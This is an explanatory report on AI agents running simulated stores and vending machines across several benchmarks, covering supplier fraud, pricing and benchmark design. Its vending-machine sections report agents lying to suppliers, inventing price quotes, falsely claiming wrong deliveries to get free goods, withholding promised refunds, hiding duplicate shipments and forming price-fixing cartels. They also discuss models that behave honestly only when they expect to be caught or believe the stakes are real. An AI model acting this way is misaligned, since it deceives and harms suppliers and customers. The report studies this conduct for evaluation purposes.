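Shi and colleagues describe how several models reacted to such evidence in representative runs. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.6 traced the complaints to a product and replaced it. Qwen3.7-Plus kept a risky product to watch it for longer, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro left its listings unchanged after refunds. When a popular product was risky, the human participants removed it and searched for a similar one to keep its customers.

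Problems such as refunds, late shipments and bad reviews affected 12.5 percent of the people's orders, compared with 9.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in its better setup, yet the people finished with about four times as much money. An agent can also give suppliers too much attention. In one setup, Qwen3.7-Max's supply chain checks grew from 14 to 34 percent of its tool calls, while it did less and less to find new products or adjust prices.

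In RetailBench, where suppliers differ in quality but never lie, agents mostly bought from the cheapest one. Among the selected runs, the highest share of orders placed with the best supplier was only about 35 percent. Zhang and colleagues ranked each chosen supplier by quality from one (best) to five. The seven models' average ranks ranged from 2.55 to 3.89, while random choice would give 3.

Buying the cheapest goods can be the right choice, even if customers return more of them. Suppose an item sells for $3.00, and customers return 2 percent of the good supplier's items and 12 percent of the cheap supplier's. If the shop can't resell returned items, the cheap supplier costs it an extra 30 cents in refunds per item sold. The cheap supplier's price has to be at least 30 cents lower to offset this, and lower still if bad reviews reduce later sales.

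The agents probably did not make this calculation often. They regularly looked up supplier prices but checked return rates and reviews less consistently. Customers returned 6.5 to 13.5 percent of what the agents sold, compared with 2 percent for the fixed set of rules that could see the hidden quality scores. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate how much of the lost profit came from the choice of supplier.

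### Scams during the negotiation

Fan and colleagues made 152 of the 576 suppliers in E-Commerce Bench fraudulent. Every product category has two or three fraudulent suppliers and seven or eight honest ones. The agent is told that some suppliers are dishonest or fail to perform as agreed, but not which ones. Each fraudulent supplier uses one of five scams.

| Scam | Suppliers | What the supplier does | Completed negotiations |
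|---|---|---|---|
| Membership fee | 31 | Refuses to sell until the agent pays ¥1,000 for member prices that never appear | 14 |
| Future discount | 31 | Promises a very low price on the next order if the agent pays a high one now | 309 |
| False urgency | 30 | Invents rival buyers, a last batch or a deadline | 133 |
| Short delivery | 30 | Charges for the full order and sends 60 to 70 percent of it | 263 |
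| Defective stock | 30 | Sends goods that customers return much more often | 444 |

Suppliers using the first three scams also have an inflated price floor. For the health product from Ridge Express in the earlier examples, an honest supplier's floor is ¥101.27 and a scammer's is ¥110.26. Across all categories, a scammer's floor is 22 percent higher on average. The inflated floor never exceeds the normal opening quote, which is the same for honest suppliers and scammers, so it can only cost an agent money if the agent bargains. An agent that always accepts the first quote pays a scammer no more than it would pay an honest supplier, apart from any membership fee.

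Scammers also reveal themselves when they bargain. Honest suppliers lowered their price by 3.9 to 9.9 percent of the reference price with each new quote, or about ¥8 to ¥20 for the health product. The three types of scammer lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.7 percent, or about ¥2 to ¥3. The agent can use this evidence without proving fraud, by treating the scammer as a hard bargainer and buying from a cheaper supplier.

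Only scammers sell memberships in this simulation, so the membership offer is never honest. It promises prices at about 30 percent of the reference price, which is ¥60 for the health product. An agent that normally pays ¥116 would save ¥14,000 on 250 units at that price, so the ¥1,000 fee would be a reasonable gamble if there were even an 8 percent chance that the supplier was honest.

Agents made only three payments in the 90 runs, two by Gemini 3.5 Flash and one by Qwen3.5-Plus. In one run, GPT-5.5 turned down a membership from a supplier called Titan Commerce in January. In September, the supplier offered the membership again and quoted the same price for the same electric shaver, ¥375.65.

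### Short deliveries and defective stock

Suppliers using the other two scams have honest price floors and behave normally in conversation. They lower their prices about as quickly as some honest suppliers do, so even a careful agent can't identify them before its first order.

A short delivery leaves clear evidence, but the agent has to look for it. In October of one run, GPT-5.5 ordered 150 packs of ibuprofen at ¥112 each from Vertex Supply. Six days later, a notice listed 103 packs as delivered. The agent had paid ¥16,800, or ¥163 per pack received. No message showed both quantities, and the agent did not compare its warehouse stock with its orders. It placed 17 orders with short-delivery suppliers that year.

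A small first order limits the loss if a supplier delivers less than the agent paid for. If a supplier sends only 65 percent of a 250-unit order at ¥116 per unit, the agent loses about ¥10,000 worth of goods. With a 20-unit order, it loses about ¥800 worth and still learns that the supplier delivers short. The trial costs almost nothing extra, since E-Commerce Bench suppliers give no discount for quantity. A one-unit order would not expose a cheat, however, because the simulator always delivers at least one unit. A real fraudster might also fill small orders honestly and wait for a large one.

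Defective stock takes longer to detect. It raises a product's return rate to 40 percent or twice the normal rate, whichever is higher, up to 95 percent. Returns arrive three to seven days after the agent ships an order. In July, GPT-5.5 bought 12 smartphones at ¥720 from a supplier called Crystal Direct. Before reordering in August, it checked a tool that traces returns, which showed four phones sold and none returned. It told the supplier that the phones had a "clean return history" and ordered 20 more at ¥740. Ten days later, customers were returning half of the phones sold from the first batch.

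The agent did check, but four sales were too few and too recent to show whether the stock was bad. Suppose customers normally return 10 percent of a product and would return 40 percent if it were defective. After 20 sales, the agent could treat five or more returns as a sign of bad stock. This rule would be wrong about one time in 20, whether the stock was good or bad. The agent would also have to wait a week after shipping the last of those 20 items.

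### Why mixed stock hides the source

This test works only if all of the product came from one supplier. The simulator keeps a single return rate for each product, based on the defective share of all deliveries so far:

return rate = (1 − defective share) × normal rate + defective share × defective rate

If an agent buys 100 units from an honest supplier and 100 from a fraudulent one, half of the deliveries are defective. At the rates above, every unit, including the good ones, has a 25 percent chance of being returned. The return-tracing tool lists the suppliers that delivered the product, but both appear equally bad.

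The mixture also makes later suppliers look worse. Suppose the agent happens to drop the right supplier and buys 200 more units from honest ones. A quarter of all units delivered so far are still defective, so the return rate is 17.5 percent, even if the agent sold the last bad unit months ago. The agent could easily blame a new, honest supplier. A real warehouse can avoid this problem by labelling each batch.

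In the simulation, the agent can buy each product from one supplier at a time and record when it switches. This makes a bad supplier easier to identify but leaves the agent without a tested backup if that supplier closes.

### How much agents spent on fraud

Fan and colleagues measure fraud avoidance by the share of an agent's purchasing money that goes to fraudulent suppliers. An agent that divided its money evenly among all suppliers would give them about 26 percent. All 18 models did better, with averages between 0.12 and 20.11 percent.

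| Model | Fraud's share of spending | Yearly spending on fraud | Final assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.12% | ¥400 | ¥259,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.46% | ¥49,700 | ¥805,000 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.59% | ¥535,600 | ¥702,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.48% | ¥689,100 | ¥1,431,000 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 20.11% | ¥13,100 | ¥1,100 |

The models contacted fraudulent suppliers roughly in proportion to how many there were, but differed more in how often they then ordered from them. Claude Opus 4.7 ordered from 4.0 percent of the fraudulent suppliers it contacted, and GPT-5.6 Sol from 31.7 percent. A low rate suggests good judgment but doesn't prove it, because the records don't show whether an agent rejected a supplier or just stopped writing to it.

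The ranking is also unstable. For 15 of the 18 models, the share of spending that went to fraudulent suppliers had a standard deviation across five runs that was larger than its average. Claude Opus 4.7 had a near-perfect result, with one order from a fraudulent supplier in five simulated years. Qwen3.7-Max averaged 9.85 percent because it spent about half its money in one run on a single fraudulent supplier. It bought nothing from fraudulent suppliers in the other four runs.

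Agents often reordered from fraudulent suppliers. Of 1,141 agreements with these suppliers, 943 involved a product that the agent bought from the same supplier at least twice in a run. The 943 include the first purchase in each series, and some repeat orders came before the agent could have seen any missing goods or returns. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often agents ignored clear evidence of fraud.

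For 17 of the 18 models, deals with fraudulent suppliers made up a larger share of negotiations in the second half of a run than in the first. The increase was 15 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol but less than half a point for Claude Opus 4.7. One possible reason is that a supplier of defective goods seems honest at first and then receives regular orders. Agents may also forget which suppliers cheated them, or turn to unfamiliar suppliers as their businesses grow. Fan and colleagues did not test these explanations.

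### Why the top earner ranked 16th

GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most money but came 16th of 18 in avoiding fraud. This was possible partly because many of the scams leave room for profit. The health product sells for about ¥200. If an agent pays ¥116 a unit and receives 65 percent of its order, each unit received costs ¥178, which still leaves a small profit before other costs. Scams based on price cost agents less. Across all models, the average results correspond to a price of about ¥144 from suppliers that promised a future discount, compared with ¥134 from honest suppliers.

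Defective stock costs the agent less in the simulation than it would in a real shop, because the agent can sell a returned item again at full price. Under the published profit formula, with low shipping and storage costs, if customers normally return 25 percent of the health product, a defective rate of 50 percent lowers the profit on each unit a customer finally keeps only from about ¥77 to ¥73. The agent loses more in time and demand, because customers keep 50 of every 100 items sold instead of 75. Returns also damage the store's reputation.

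The cost of fraud depends heavily on what the agent sells. In Sports & Outdoor stores, the average opening quote is 58 percent of the reference price, so an agent that receives only 65 percent of its order still pays less per unit than it can charge. In Auto & Hardware stores, even the lowest price an honest supplier accepts averages 86 percent of the reference price. The same short delivery raises the cost per unit received to 132 percent of the reference price, and the agent loses money on every unit.

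The low cost of fraud does not fully excuse GPT-5.6 Sol's carelessness in choosing suppliers. If all of its ¥689,100 had gone to short-delivery suppliers, replacing the missing goods would have cost roughly ¥241,000, though some of the money went to other scams. That is less than the ¥626,000 by which it beat Claude Fable 5, so fraud did not threaten its lead, but it is still a large sum to lose. Checking the warehouse after each of its 282 yearly orders would have taken fewer than five working days in total. The agent was very good at growing a business, and the test rewarded growth much more than care.

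### Clients that change the deal

In *YC-Bench* (2026), the cheats are customers instead of suppliers. The agent runs a startup for a simulated year, choosing contracts and assigning employees to them. About 35 percent of the customers are adversarial. They offer an attractive contract, then triple the work after the agent accepts.

This kind of cheating can cost much more than a short delivery. Suppose a contract pays $30,000 for work that costs $15,000. If the client triples the work, the cost rises to $45,000 and the agent loses $15,000, as much as it would have earned from an honest client. The company's payroll also grows over time, so it is less able to absorb such losses later.

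In *YC-Bench*, only three of the 12 models increased their starting capital. Adversarial clients are one of several causes, and the result doesn't isolate their effect. Using a scratchpad for notes was the best single predictor of success. Notes would help an agent avoid a client that had already cheated it, but they also help with planning. Each model had only three runs, according to the abstract.

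### What a fair fraud test needs

An agent can show judgment only when it has evidence about a supplier. In E-Commerce Bench, a first order from a supplier of defective goods is bad luck, because nothing in the supplier's behavior reveals the problem. Ordering again from a supplier that has delivered fewer goods than it was paid for is a mistake, because the agent has already seen the shortfall. A fairer score would count only the money an agent spends after it has such evidence, and would measure the agent's losses instead of everything it paid.

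The evidence should also resemble what a real buyer would see. Fan and colleagues found that the suppliers' email addresses in their benchmark end in an identification number, and that honest suppliers have lower numbers than fraudulent ones in every category. An agent that noticed this could avoid all fraud from the addresses alone. The tested models apparently did not notice, since they contacted fraudulent suppliers about as often as honest ones. Similarly, only fraudulent suppliers sell memberships, so an agent can safely refuse every membership offer. If some honest suppliers also sold them, the agent would have to judge each offer.

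The rate of fraud affects how suspicious an agent should be. Suppose an agent correctly rejects 80 percent of fraudulent suppliers but also rejects 10 percent of honest ones. At E-Commerce Bench's fraud rate of 26 percent, about three quarters of its rejections would be correct, compared with about one in seven at a fraud rate of 2 percent. Fan and colleagues do not give a real fraud rate for comparison, but 26 percent seems high for an established marketplace.

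However, a low fraud rate makes the test less efficient. If 2 percent of suppliers were fraudulent, an agent that contacted 30 of them would meet no fraud in more than half of its runs. Designers could keep the high rate to collect enough cases and then run the same agents at a lower rate to see whether their caution becomes too expensive.

An agent in E-Commerce Bench loses very little by refusing an honest supplier, because it can write to another. Every category has at least seven honest suppliers, all with the same price floor for a given product. In a real business, the rejected supplier might be the only one that sells a particular product or can deliver in time.

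Designers could run each agent with only honest suppliers, both with and without the warning about dishonesty. Any consistent drop in profit with the warning would come from unnecessary caution. A third set of runs, with the warning and with fraudulent suppliers added, would show how much the agent loses to fraud itself.

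## Agents that deceive suppliers and fix prices with rivals

Language models running simulated vending machines have lied to suppliers, kept goods they had not paid for, ignored refund requests and agreed on prices with competing agents. Most of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, whose reports quote the agents' emails, notes and written reasoning.

### Several machines at one location

Vending-Bench Arena is a version of Vending-Bench 2 in which several agents each run a vending machine at the same location. They can email each other and trade, but Andon Labs scores each agent separately. An agent's sales depend on its rivals' prices as well as its own, because customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

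Suppose three agents each run a machine selling the same drink, which costs them $1.50 a bottle, and customers want 30 bottles a day. If all three charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and earns $6.50. If one cuts its price to $2.14, it sells all 30 and earns $19.20, while the others earn nothing. If the others match the cut the next day, each agent earns $6.40. The agent that cut its price first has gained $12.70 in one day and loses only ten cents a day from then on.

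The rivals may respond with an even lower price. If the agents undercut each other down to $1.51, each earns ten cents a day, and the first agent loses its gain within two days. Agents that will compete for a year therefore have a reason to keep a price agreement. That reason weakens near the end of the year, when rivals have little time left to retaliate. Customers pay 64 cents less per bottle in the price war than under the agreement.

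The instructions encourage agents to think only about money, stating that the agent's "primary goal is to maximize profits and your bank account balance" over the year. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, quotes a further instruction to "do what it takes to maximize profits". In at least one Arena test, the prompt also threatened less profitable agents with shutdown, according to *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

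### Claude Opus 4.6 organises a cartel

The first of these reports to attract wide attention appeared in February 2026 and concerned Claude Opus 4.6. In the Arena, it competed with Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and proposed that they all charge $2.50 for soda, chips and candy and $3.00 for water. Opus 4.6 recruited all three rivals, according to Claude World, a website that summarised the report. According to Inc., it also steered them towards expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret.

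Opus 4.6 lied to suppliers as well. It told one supplier that it ordered more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, and received a 40 percent price cut. But it had been buying from the supplier's competitors, and it placed only one more order with the supplier. It told another supplier that it had quotes of 50 to 80 cents for chips, but Claude World reports that no such quotes appeared in the simulation's data.

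In the most detailed example, Opus 4.6 had promised a $3.50 refund to a customer called Bonnie but had not sent it. In its reasoning, it considered telling her that the payment was on its way, rejected this as dishonest, decided to pay after all, then changed its mind again and turned to the next day's delivery. Anthropic points out that each email or payment takes significant simulated time, so the agent was right to treat time as an important factor.

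At the end of the year, Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies and credited it with saving hundreds of dollars. Futurism reported that the model's average final balance in the solo test was about $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro. Withheld refunds could explain only a small part of that lead.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5

In May, Andon Labs found no deception in its runs of Claude Opus 4.8. The model still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether another agent might use a reporting tool against it, concluded that the rules allowed price coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. It also threatened rivals with a price war if they left an agreement.

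Opus 4.8 earned much less than Opus 4.7, which had lied in earlier tests. Part of the gap may be due to Opus 4.8's honesty, since Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. But Opus 4.8 also lost money to scams and often left its machine mostly empty, so the comparison can't show how much lying raised earnings.

Claude Fable 5, tested in June, went back to some of the old tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed price agreements. Opus 4.8 accepted some of them, but GPT-5.5 accepted none. Fable 5 still finished last. A cartel that leaves out one competitor can easily backfire, because that competitor can attract the cartel's customers by charging slightly less.

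In separate internal business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in four of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form a cartel, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten. Their emails also suggest a difference. Fable 5 sent other agents about six times as many messages as Opus 4.8 did, and the share about coordination was more than twice as high.

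In one run, Fable 5 described price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices.

### A price floor broken by its proposer

In July, Claude Opus 5 played against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents wrote to each other under human names. They knew their rivals were AI models but not which ones.

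In the best-known episode, three agents were each buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch passage quoted by Reece (2026). The worked example above uses these prices.

*Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian account of the same TechCrunch report, describes what followed. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation but decided not to report it because it considered the move competitive rather than fraudulent. When Opus 5 matched the price of $2.14, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a fine or disqualification. Management acknowledged every message but never took action.

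Opus 5 broke 11 agreements across all the games, while its rivals Sol and Kimi K3 broke two and one respectively. *Una IA gestionó un negocio sin supervisión humana y eligió mentir* (Miranda, 2026) reports that Opus 5 promised Kimi K3 that one pact would last all year, secretly broke it after 12 days and waited another week to admit it. Opus 5 also sent an email proposing an end to a price war while planning further price cuts on its most profitable products.

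Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games. It refused on ethical grounds in early rounds but later gave in. It once suggested that the agents divide the product lines between them, wrongly reasoning that this would not be an anticompetitive agreement. If one machine sells all the water and another sells all the soda, neither has a competitor to keep its prices down, and US law treats such a division much like price fixing.

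The model later tried to become a wholesaler to its rivals. It offered them discounts if they kept to agreed retail prices. This would have let it punish any rival that cut prices by charging that rival more for supplies. Sol refused and repeatedly reported it. Opus 5 falsely told a supplier that it had opened a box and found the wrong items, and received 72 free units.

Despite these tactics, Opus 5 did not win the competition. TechFeed reports final Arena balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) credits Opus 5 with the highest balance, $11,182, but that figure is its average from the solo test, where it had no rivals to collude with.

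### Lies without cartels

The September tests covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. Each model ran a vending machine alone six times, and the three then played four Arena games against each other. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three deceived suppliers but none colluded.

Models often misremember prices, so a false price alone is weak evidence of dishonesty. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure when it wrote the statement, or if its reasoning shows that it invented the figure on purpose. This rule excludes honest mistakes, but it may also miss lies told after the true figure had dropped out of the model's history.

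Opus 5.5 clearly met the test. In one run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. For example, it listed a can of Coca-Cola at 95 cents when it had paid about $1.20. It also claimed to have bought at those prices for months, when it had dealt with the distributor for about three weeks.

In another run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda. Its supplier had refused its request for a $1.00 price, but it told a competing supplier that it was currently paying $1.00. The new supplier matched that price. This happened on the sixth day, so a machine that sold ten sodas a day would save about $1,260 over the rest of the year. An honest request might also have won some of that discount.

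Grok 4.7 asked one wholesaler to lower its price from $2.55 to $2.45, then told another supplier that the first already charged $2.45. It refused most customer refunds, lied to rivals, and wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. A written policy is stronger evidence against a model than a single lie, because the agent will read it again and repeat the behavior.

GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers. It also kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for, and continued selling stock it had promised to withdraw. It won three of the four Arena games, with an average balance of $10,530, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

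The solo results show that an agent can make a lot of money without lying:

| Model | Average balance after a solo year | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Made a false claim to obtain free goods |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers, hid duplicate shipments and refused most refunds |
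| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories and refused refunds |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The table doesn't show whether lying raised Opus 5.5's earnings or would have raised GPT-6 Astra's even higher, because the models differ in too many other skills.

### Bluffs, lies and theft

Some of this conduct is close to ordinary bargaining. If an agent is willing to pay $1.40 for a can but writes that it hopes to pay $1.20, it is hiding its limit, as suppliers expect buyers to do. Even "I can't go above $1.20" is a familiar bluff, which the supplier can test by refusing.

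An agent that invents a quote from another supplier lies about a fact outside the negotiation. The supplier it is negotiating with may cut its price to avoid losing the order, and can't easily check the quote. The false claim about wrong items in a box goes further, because the supplier sends free goods to correct an error that never happened. Real buyers tell both kinds of lie, but a supplier that could prove the claim about wrong items was false would have good grounds to demand payment for the goods.

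An agent can keep goods it hasn't paid for or withhold a refund it promised without persuading anyone, because it already has something that belongs to someone else. A duplicate shipment may be the supplier's mistake, but an agent that hides it is choosing to profit from that mistake.

Price fixing harms customers even when the members of a cartel are completely honest with each other. Matching a competitor's posted price without an agreement is ordinary competition. Breaking a price-fixing agreement helps customers. When GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor by a cent, it deceived its rivals but saved its customers a cent a bottle. Opus 5's 11 broken agreements are therefore a poor measure of how much harm it would have done in a real market.

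### What misconduct costs the agent

A lie is profitable on average if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A real business faces several possible penalties, but the simulation includes only some of them.

| Possible cost | In a real business | In Vending-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A supplier can ask to see a rival's quote or check its delivery records | A supplier matched an invented quote; rivals notice undercutting when their sales fall |
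| Lost custom | Customers may avoid a dishonest or expensive shop | Arena customers move to the cheapest machine |
| Reputation | Reviews and word of mouth can reduce sales for months | The listed influences on sales are price, weekday, season and weather |
| Refunds | Customers can dispute a card payment | Customers write again, which takes up the agent's time |
| Law | Price fixing is a crime in the United States, and fraud can lead to prosecution | Agents could report each other in the July games, but management never acted |

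Agents in the Arena therefore penalize each other for one kind of misconduct. An agent that betrays its partners may face a price war, and a cartel that charges too much may lose its customers to an outsider. An agent that lies to a supplier or ignores a refund request faces much less risk.

A realistic penalty would be easy to add. Suppose one in five customers who are refused a $3.50 refund disputes the card payment, and each dispute costs the agent $20. Refusing would then cost $4 on average, more than the refund itself. A small loss of future sales would have a similar effect. MerchantBench and E-Commerce Bench already reduce demand in their online stores after poor service.

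Designers can also remove the reward for inventing quotes. Suppliers in E-Commerce Bench ignore rival offers, so an agent gains nothing by citing one, whether it is real or invented. A better rule would let the supplier ask for proof of a competing offer and lower its price only if the agent had received one.

### Profit pressure or a game

How alarming the lies are depends partly on what the models think they are doing. A poker player who bluffs is not dishonest, because everyone has accepted the rules. The vending agents may also see their test as a game, since they are told to maximize one number, their suppliers may cheat them and management ignores complaints. Fable 5 reasoned in one run that it could skip a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". If an agent is sure that nobody real loses money, its lies are weaker evidence of how it would treat real people. The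 section "Exploiting the simulator or judging the business" discusses how often agents recognise a test.

The game explanation is incomplete. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times but kept lying to suppliers. Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to elicit it. A player who thought anything was allowed would have no reason for these limits. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5 avoids the conduct that is easiest to detect. Alternatively, its training may have covered obvious fraud more thoroughly than dishonest bargaining.

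Models also behaved differently in much the same business. GPT-6 Astra never lied, and GPT-5.5 turned down every cartel that Fable 5 proposed. The misconduct must therefore depend partly on the model, not only on the pressure to make money.

Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, worries that it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment, Vending Times reports. This uncertainty makes the game explanation less reassuring. A model that behaves well only when it believes the stakes are real could mistake a live business for a simulation and cheat real suppliers, believing that it was harming nobody.

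The tests do not show how often this would happen. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* rightly cautions that the result does not prove how Opus 5 would behave in a live business. A real company would probably give its agent instructions about the law and have someone read the complaints.

### Changing the prompt or the penalty

Anthropic thinks the Vending-Bench 2 prompt is unusually direct in inviting the model to pursue one goal regardless of the consequences, but is not certain how much the wording contributed to Opus 4.6's behavior. The company advises developers to be more careful with Opus 4.6 than with earlier models when they tell it to maximize a narrow measure of success. Anthropic does not expect such prompts to greatly increase more extreme misuse.

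The prospect of punishment seems to affect some decisions. In one case, Opus 4.8 declined to collude on the grounds that it was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, had instead cited the importance of ethics and integrity when it refused. Either motive may be enough if a company can monitor its agent closely, but an agent that refuses only to avoid being caught is less safe when nobody is watching, as in the July games.

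Financial trouble may also lead agents to misbehave. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues (2026) ran 58 simulations of agent-run businesses, many of which went bankrupt. They found that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses. The options open to a struggling agent were often harmful, such as activity on the dark web. Vending-Bench agents usually misbehave while making a profit, so losses can't be the only trigger.

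Competition may also influence misconduct. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* describes misconduct as more pronounced in the Arena than in the solo test. Some of that difference is inevitable, because an agent in the solo test has no rivals to form a cartel with. Comparing lies to suppliers would be more informative, because agents have the same opportunity to lie to them in both tests.

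Changes to the model can also have narrow effects. Opus 5 joined cartels in all six of its games, while Opus 5.5 joined none in its four. The two models faced different rivals, but Opus 5.5's repeated refusals suggest that the model did change. This change did not extend to how it treated suppliers or handled refunds.

A direct test would keep the model and the business the same and vary one condition at a time. One group of runs could use the original prompt, a second could add an instruction to obey the law and deal honestly, and a third could keep the original prompt but have management fine agents for proven misconduct. If the added instruction ended the lies, a company could attribute them to the original prompt. If only the fines ended them, the company would need to monitor the agent. A solo year costs $104 in computing fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5. Six runs per group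 would therefore cost about $1,900 with GPT-6 Sol and $8,600 with Opus 5.5.

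## What separates high-scoring agents from low-scoring ones

In late September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Vending-Bench 2 with an average balance of $15,515, followed by GPT-6 Sol with $14,428. Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model, came 12th in November, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report. The model bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Based on the September figures, 12th place corresponds to a balance of roughly $7,500 to $8,000.

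Small gaps in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by $245, but Andon Labs gives margins of $2,094 and $1,181 around their averages. Progress over time is much clearer, with the best score rising by about $822 a month. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000, four times what GPT-6 Astra earned.

The ranking also leaves out the cost of running the models. Andon Labs reports that a simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. If the profits were real, those fees would cut GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-6 Sol from $1,087 to $381.

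Andon Labs observes that the leading models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and buy products at good prices. Researchers can use other business simulations to check whether these habits explain high profits.

### Steady activity is not enough

In MerchantBench, an agent can act twice a day. Shi and colleagues measured steadiness by the share of these opportunities in which the agent used at least one tool, and recorded the lowest share in any 30-day period. They ran each model with both ReAct, software that runs a minimal loop of reasoning and tool calls, and Hermes, which adds code execution, planning, memory and reusable skills.

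| Who ran the store | Final assets (yuan) | Orders | Profit margin | Lowest 30-day activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 217,610 | 9,442 | 35.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59,460 | 1,929 | 46.9% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52,930 | 3,251 | 40.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40,890 | 996 | 51.3% | 99.4% |
| Simple rule | 24,480 | 1,605 | 40.3% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.6, Hermes | 23,960 | 3,398 | 26.8% | 17.8% |

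Qwen3.7-Max earned more than any other model despite long periods of inactivity, while the rule acted every day and earned less than half as much. Among the 16 combinations of model and software, those that used more tools tended to earn more. But poor performance can cause inactivity as well as result from it. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that its store could not recover and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods.

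An agent can also stop for no good reason. On day 282 of one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly remembered that the test would end on day 285 and stopped filling empty places in its store, even though 83 days were left.

The software around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. Hermes raised final assets by 53.3 percent on average and nearly tripled Qwen3.7-Max's result, from 20,660 to 59,460 yuan. One possible advantage is the ability to run code. At the start of one run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a short program to price 50 products. For each product with a purchase cost of c yuan, it calculated:

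price = max(1.70c, c + 6)

GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied each product's cost by 1.7 and rounded up to a price ending in 0.9, so a product that cost 10 yuan sold for 17.90. A fixed multiple of cost is a sensible first guess because demand in MerchantBench has constant elasticity. Charging 1.7 times cost earns the most when the elasticity is about 2.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had no access to the true elasticities, so it needed sales data to improve on the guess.

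### How three beginners beat the models

The three people in MerchantBench had never run an online store, but they finished with 3.7 times as much money as the best combination of model and software. They earned more because they sold almost five times as many items. They made less per order, about 23 yuan compared with 29 for Qwen3.7-Max, after subtracting the 3,000 yuan they started with.

Both kept about 49 products on sale, close to the limit of 50, so the people must have chosen products that sold better or priced them more attractively. Shi and colleagues ranked each store's products by their real demand each month. In June, the average product in the people's stores had higher demand than 56 percent of the catalogue, and by December and January it had higher demand than over 80 percent. The models improved less, or less consistently, and the simple rule's products stayed near the middle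 of the catalogue.

As their cash grew, the people also tried more expensive products and went back to cheaper ones when the results were disappointing. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6 kept buying in much the same price range all year.

Three people are too few to estimate how well beginners usually do. The model results are uncertain too, since each combination had three runs and Qwen3.7-Max's results had a standard deviation of 55 percent of their average. But choosing the best of 16 combinations favors the models, so the large gap is good evidence that they missed profits a beginner could find. The gap does not show that people would outperform models in a business where success depends on fast calculation or constant monitoring.

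### A textbook rule for ordering stock

AutoVend compares models with a fixed program that sees only what the agents can see. The program decides how much stock to hold with a standard formula from inventory theory, the *critical ratio*:

critical ratio = cost of a missed sale / (cost of a missed sale + cost of an unsold item)

If a missed sale loses $1 in profit and an unsold item costs 25 cents in storage and waste, the shop should hold enough stock to meet demand 80 percent of the time, because 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The program estimates demand from the past 30 days and refills the machines weekly. It stocks what has sold well and adjusts prices through small trials.

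The program finished with 210,970 yuan. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 309,350 yuan and beat the program in all three runs. The other four models averaged between 91,520 and 148,430 yuan, and none of their 12 runs beat the program. All 15 model runs ended above the opening balance of 40,000 yuan.

This comparison rules out missing information as the reason the four weaker models scored low. The program's main advantage is that its designers already knew what kind of business it would run, while the models had to work out a method. Each model had only three runs, all in the same simulated world. Changing the world's random numbers moved the program's result by about 1 percent, so its score was not due to luck.

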